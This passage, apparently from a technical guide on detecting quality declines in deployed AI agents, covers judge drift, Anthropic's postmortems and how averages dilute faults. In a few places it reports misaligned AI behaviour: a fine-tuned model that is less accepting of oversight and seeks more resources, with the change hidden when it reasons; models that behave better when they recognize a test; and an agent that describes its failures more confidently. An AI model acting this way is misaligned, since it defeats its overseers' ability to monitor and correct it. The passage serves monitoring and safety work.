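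In half of those 120 runs, the agent had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, since nobody can trust the agent's scores until the judge is fixed. The rule is reasonable, but it means 53 of the 110 correct verdicts left a real decline unreported. After a "judge" verdict, the team should restore the old judge or recalibrate the new one, then score the recent sessions again.

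The method failed when anchor data was too sparse. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring only at every 20th position, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the system, in a test with an artificial shift and a guard window of 50. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring at every fifth position, it misattributed none. The anchor alarm took a median of 420 positions (21 re-scorings) in the sparse version and 120 positions (24 re-scorings) in the full one. Both versions needed about the same amount of evidence, so the sparse one was slower mainly because it collected evidence at a quarter of the rate.

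The full version cost about 0.64 times as much as scoring every item with the strong judge. Monitoring the agent accounted for the 0.43 given earlier, and the anchors added about 0.20. With the stricter prompt and the widest guard window, the total on assistant responses was 0.68 to 0.71. For a team that already uses its strong judge on every session, the anchors would add about 20% to the judging cost.

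For the example agent, a guard window of 300 means waiting a day and a half before attributing the alarm to the agent. At ten extra failures a day, about 15 extra sessions would fail during that wait. Re-scoring a batch of stored sessions as soon as the alarm goes off would avoid most of the wait.

### When the average gap hides a changed judge

Li's method tracks the judge's average gap, which can stay steady while the judge changes in other ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the older one. The newer Gemma showed no clear average shift on the main set, but it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Those changes would largely cancel out in the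 average on an anchor set that mixes weak and strong proposals.

The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed anything wrong. An agent scored by such a judge could get much worse without its average rating changing.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a team switches versions. It asks three questions in order:

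1. Do more than half the scores land on one value, or does the judge barely separate sound items from flawed ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the old and new judges rank the items more differently than either one does when it scores them twice? If so, re-score the old items or keep the old judge.
3. Do the two judges put more than 10% of items on different sides of the pass mark? If so, convert the old scores to the new scale.

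The researchers chose these limits after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two other pairs of models. Under the audit, the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 required converting the scores. On a larger set of proposals, conversion reduced the share of pass/fail verdicts on which the two versions disagreed from 33% to 19%. After replacing a judge, a team should therefore measure a new baseline even if it has converted the old scores.

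### Does a judge's bias cancel out?

A judge that is always four points too strict doesn't distort a before-and-after comparison. Kaplan argues that a monitoring team therefore needs a consistent judge more than a highly capable one, and can monitor an agent built on a stronger model than the judge. However, the judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

But a judge can stay the same while its errors change, because they depend on its input. This happened in Chen and colleagues' coding test, which sent GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems directly to an automatic checker rather than a language model. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which kept the checker from running it. With the extra text removed, the March pass rate was still 52%, but the June rate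 rose to 70%.

The 10% result was still a failure for any product that ran the code directly, but as a measure of programming skill, it showed change in the wrong direction.

The same thing can hide a decline. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the example agent's successful sessions and 10% of its failed ones. At a true rate of 85%, it reports

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 15% = 78%.

Then the true rate falls to 80%, and the agent also starts to describe its failures more confidently, so that the judge passes 30% of them. The reported rate is

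0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 78%.

Because the judge hasn't changed, scores on the anchors don't shift, and re-scoring old sessions shows no problem. A change in the mix of tasks can also keep the judge's biases from canceling out if the judge is stricter on some kinds of request than on others.

People have to label recent sessions to find this kind of error, because the anchors contain only the agent's old style of answer. In the example, about 2% of the sessions the judge passed before the change were actually failures, compared with nearly 8% afterwards. Someone who checked 100 recent passes against the system's records would find about eight failures instead of two.

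## What will a well-set alarm still miss?

An alarm can detect only changes that move its metric. If a fault affects few sessions, or appears only under conditions the tests don't cover, the score may hardly change, and no choice of threshold will help. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which users noticed that Claude had got worse but the company's evaluations didn't show it. The accounts give enough detail to consider, for each fault, whether a better threshold, a longer window or a different metric would have caught it sooner.

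### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that began in August 2025 and took until September to fix. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August.

Suppose the example agent had run on Sonnet 4, and its success rate on the misrouted 0.8% of sessions had been 55% instead of 85%. Its overall success rate would have fallen by 0.24 points. An 80% chance of detecting that drop requires about 174,000 sessions, or more than two years of the agent's traffic. Even if every misrouted session had failed, detection would have taken about 108 days, but the share stayed at 0.8% for only 24 days. A lower threshold would mostly have added false alarms. Anthropic has far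 more traffic, but more traffic doesn't reduce the ordinary daily variation from servers and tools, which could easily obscure a drop of a quarter of a point.

Anthropic could have split the score by server type. This would have worked much better because the misrouted requests all went to the same kind of server. Sixteen sessions are enough to tell a success rate of 55% from one of 85% with the usual error rates, and the example agent would have misrouted that many in ten days.

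It also matters whether a team counts requests or users. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the notice on its status page, said the routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Yet about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. Charting how many users have a sharp drop in their own success rate could reveal this pattern when an average over requests doesn't.

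The second bug, a wrong server setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. An automatic check could count the stray characters without a judge. If such a check normally fired on one session in 10,000, the example agent would get two hits in one day by chance about once in 14 years. If a fault raised the rate to one in 100, an alarm set at two hits in a day would go off in less than two days on average, even though the success rate would have fallen by less than a percentage point. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

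It is harder to find a metric that matches the remaining bug. A compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes caused the model to discard its most likely next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated conditions such as whether debugging tools were on. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer. Such a test has no sampling noise, so it needs no threshold, but it could have caught this bug only if it used one of the configurations in which the bug appeared.

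Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The evaluations also didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still finishes the task. Anthropic also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A test suite that bypasses the production router can't detect a routing error, however many tasks it has.

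### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026 and traces users' complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In force | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those that kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
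| Prompt instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Those using Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

The changes had different dates and affected different sessions, so their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

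No alarm setting would have prevented the first change, which was deliberate. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic went back to high effort after five weeks. An alarm on task success might have fired, but the team already knew about the loss and had accepted it. The team lacked a good estimate of how much that loss mattered to users.

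The deletion bug is a better test of monitoring. Suppose 5% of the example agent's sessions sit idle for over an hour before being resumed, and the bug cuts their success rate from 85% to 55%. The overall rate falls by 1.5 points, which takes about 22 days of traffic to detect, but the bug lasted only 15. With ten resumed sessions a day, tracking their success rate separately would reveal the fall within two days. Whoever releases a change usually knows which sessions it should affect and can add a temporary chart for them. This change was meant to apply only to idle sessions, so the team could have charted those, even though few teams would otherwise think of splitting their traffic by idle time.

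A probe suite that runs each task from start to finish would not have triggered the bug, because no session would sit idle for an hour. Another change, to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so tests of the public version missed it too. Code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests also missed it. Anthropic believes the deleted reasoning prevented the system from reusing stored work, and that this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out faster than expected. A chart of the computation used per resumed session might therefore have shown a clear jump without anyone having to judge quality.

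The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, detecting the drop reliably with the 200-task suite described earlier would take about seven runs with the instruction and seven without. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were, and one of many evaluations may show a drop by chance. But the drop appeared on the same evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely.

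A longer window on live traffic would not have helped with a change that lasted four days, and a rolling baseline could have hidden it. On 16 April, a 28-day baseline would have started on 19 March, and at least one of the earlier problems was present on all but five of those 28 days.

### How an average dilutes a fault

If a fault affects a share s of sessions and lowers their success rate by D points, the overall rate falls by

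s × D.

The number of sessions needed to detect a fall is inversely proportional to the square of the fall's size. When s is 5%, detecting the fall therefore takes 400 times as many sessions with the overall average as with a separate score for the affected group. But only one session in 20 belongs to that group, so the separate score detects the fall only about 20 times sooner.

More data can't always make up for the dilution. Li's pooled monitor never detected the simulated decline on one topic, and the 0.05 margin for baseline errors may help explain why. With six equally common topics, a fall of 0.2 on one of them lowers the overall average by only 0.033. That is smaller than the margin, so in a pooled betting test with the same margin, the evidence of a decline would shrink on average for as long as the test ran.

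Li also placed the decline where the cheap judge couldn't detect it. Some methods for choosing which items to send to the strong judge then failed. One sent so many items that it cost almost 90% as much as scoring everything with the strong judge. Another relied on the cheap judge's predictions, which were too generous, so it did not collect more evidence. A team that sends only its low-scoring sessions to human reviewers could miss a decline for the same reason, so reviewers should also get a random sample of all sessions.

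Kaplan's preliminary experiment shows the same dilution in a model's behavior. Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behavior, including honesty about mistakes and acceptance of oversight. The overall score showed no clear sign of change, falling by 2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4). But the score for declining unneeded resources and influence fell by about 18 points, and the score for accepting oversight fell by about 16, though the second result was borderline. If the other five scores had stayed the same and all seven had counted equally, the average would have fallen by about five points, which is less than the 7.6-point fall or so that the overall score could reliably detect under the 2.8 rule.

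Scoring groups separately means running more tests, so each test must be stricter. With 20 equal groups and a correction for 20 tests, each group needs about 1.9 times as much data as it would if it were the only one tested. Even so, a group's own score reveals a fault confined to that group about ten times faster than the overall average does. But if the whole agent gets worse, the average is far better, since it uses all the sessions and needs no correction. A team should therefore keep the overall alarm and add alarms for a limited number of groups. Splitting by five features with four values each would produce 1,024 groups, leaving the example agent with about one session per group every five days.

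The group with the largest fall also tends to look worse than it is, because chance is part of why it ranked worst. When Kaplan wrote new questions about seeking resources and repeated the test, the fall was 12 points instead of 18. The team should measure a suspicious group again on new sessions before deciding how serious the fault is.

### A change that a setting hides

Splitting the score can't reveal a fault that doesn't appear in any of the sessions. Kaplan's main experiment produced such a fault in Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Kaplan trained copies of the model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The control was a copy trained only on correct answers.

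Kaplan then asked every copy the questions about seeking resources and counted how often it declined. The figures below show how much less often each copy declined than the control did.

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

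With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers declined at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the control's. With reasoning off, it declined 30 points less often. On medical questions it had not seen in training, it gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

No threshold on the reasoning-on score could have found the larger change. If two models produce the same distribution of scores, any alarm rule will fire equally often on both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. In Lorden's formula for detection delay, log(γ)/I, the information I is then zero and the delay is infinite. The true fall with reasoning on may not be exactly zero. If it is 1.2 points, finding it would take about 210 questions instead of Kaplan's 30, and the team would still have no evidence of the 30-point change.

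A little reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan allowed only 256 tokens of reasoning, the gap at 75% harmful training shrank from 21 points to 5. Filling the same space with repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the change, though this result was less certain. Reasoning may have this effect because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed the model's direct answers. It may also give the original safety training a chance to take effect. Kaplan also found that reasoning pushed every copy's score toward 100%, where differences are harder to see, but this could explain only part of a 30-point gap.

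If an agent always reasons before it answers, its users may never see the hidden behavior, and a quiet alarm accurately reflects what they experience. The risk comes when someone reduces the reasoning or turns it off. Companies do reduce it to save time and money, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, although going from high to medium effort is a much smaller change than turning reasoning off. A team can run part of its probe suite with reasoning off as a separate metric, particularly after retraining the model. It should do this before anyone shortens the agent's reasoning.

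The way a team handles unfinished answers can also hide changes. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked the question again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drop of about four points appeared at 75% harmful training. The original model almost never ran out of tokens, but the control did at least once on 30% of the questions. From that count, a team could have seen that its model had changed, but not that the change was harmful, since the control had learned only correct advice.

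These findings come from one small reasoning model, and Kaplan doesn't know whether larger ones hide as much. The test is easy to repeat on any model whose reasoning a team can switch off.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better when it recognizes it is being tested. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognized many of the company's alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". If a new version of a model recognizes a team's probe suite more often than the old one did, the suite's score could hold steady or rise while behavior with real users gets worse. A team using the diagnosis table in the previous section could then see a falling live score with a steady suite score and wrongly attribute the drop to a harder mix of requests.

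Kaplan looked for this effect. Two judge models rated how likely each question was to come from a test instead of a real user, and their ratings averaged 6 out of 7. But among the 30 questions about seeking resources, those that looked most like tests showed the same amount of change as the others. The model mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, in a condition where its behavior didn't change at all. This is reasonable evidence that test recognition didn't produce the main results.

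The experiment couldn't rule out that a model could hide a change on purpose, because Kaplan didn't train one to do so. All the questions were written for the study, so there were no real requests to compare them with. Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use. Scores from live sessions are the natural check on a deployed agent's test suite, as long as the scoring happens afterwards and doesn't change what the agent sees.

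### User reports as a second detector

In both of Anthropic's incidents, users noticed the problem before the evaluations detected it, and the company credits their reports with helping it find the causes. Users try combinations of tasks, settings and pauses that nobody put in a test suite, and they notice problems that a success rate leaves out, such as an agent that repeats itself or forgets why it started a task. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, so a report can supply the example that engineers need to reproduce a fault.

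The number of user reports is a weak signal, though. Suppose users report one in ten of the example agent's failed sessions. They would then file three reports on a normal day and four if the success rate fell to 80%. Detecting that fall with 80% probability would take about 26 days using the report count, but a little over two days using the success rate. Reports also aren't independent. After one complaint spreads online, more people may look for faults and report them, so the count can jump even though the agent hasn't changed.

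The content of the reports can be much more useful than their number. At the same reporting rate, the bug in resumed sessions would produce only about three extra reports in ten days. If all three described an agent that had forgotten what it was doing, an engineer could recognize the pattern well before it showed up in the overall success rate. In 2025 the reports were harder to combine, because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect them with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change. Marking all changes on the same chart as the reports would make such links easier to see.

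Users can be right that something has changed but wrong about why. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports on users who accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when it serves the model, but had limited some research skills during the training of Claude Fable 5.2. The users may have run into a real limit, but the exchange doesn't establish whether it caused the failures they described. A team should treat a user's account of what happened as evidence, but check the user's explanation for it.

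Complaints often arrive while the dashboard looks normal. A normal dashboard should reassure the team only to the extent that the alarm could have detected the fault in question. An alarm set at 1.96 standard errors on the example agent's daily success rate would fire on about 9% of days with the bug in resumed sessions, compared with 2.5% if nothing were wrong. A day without an alarm therefore lowers the odds that the bug exists by only about 6%. An engineer who has three matching complaints should try to reproduce them, even if every chart looks normal.
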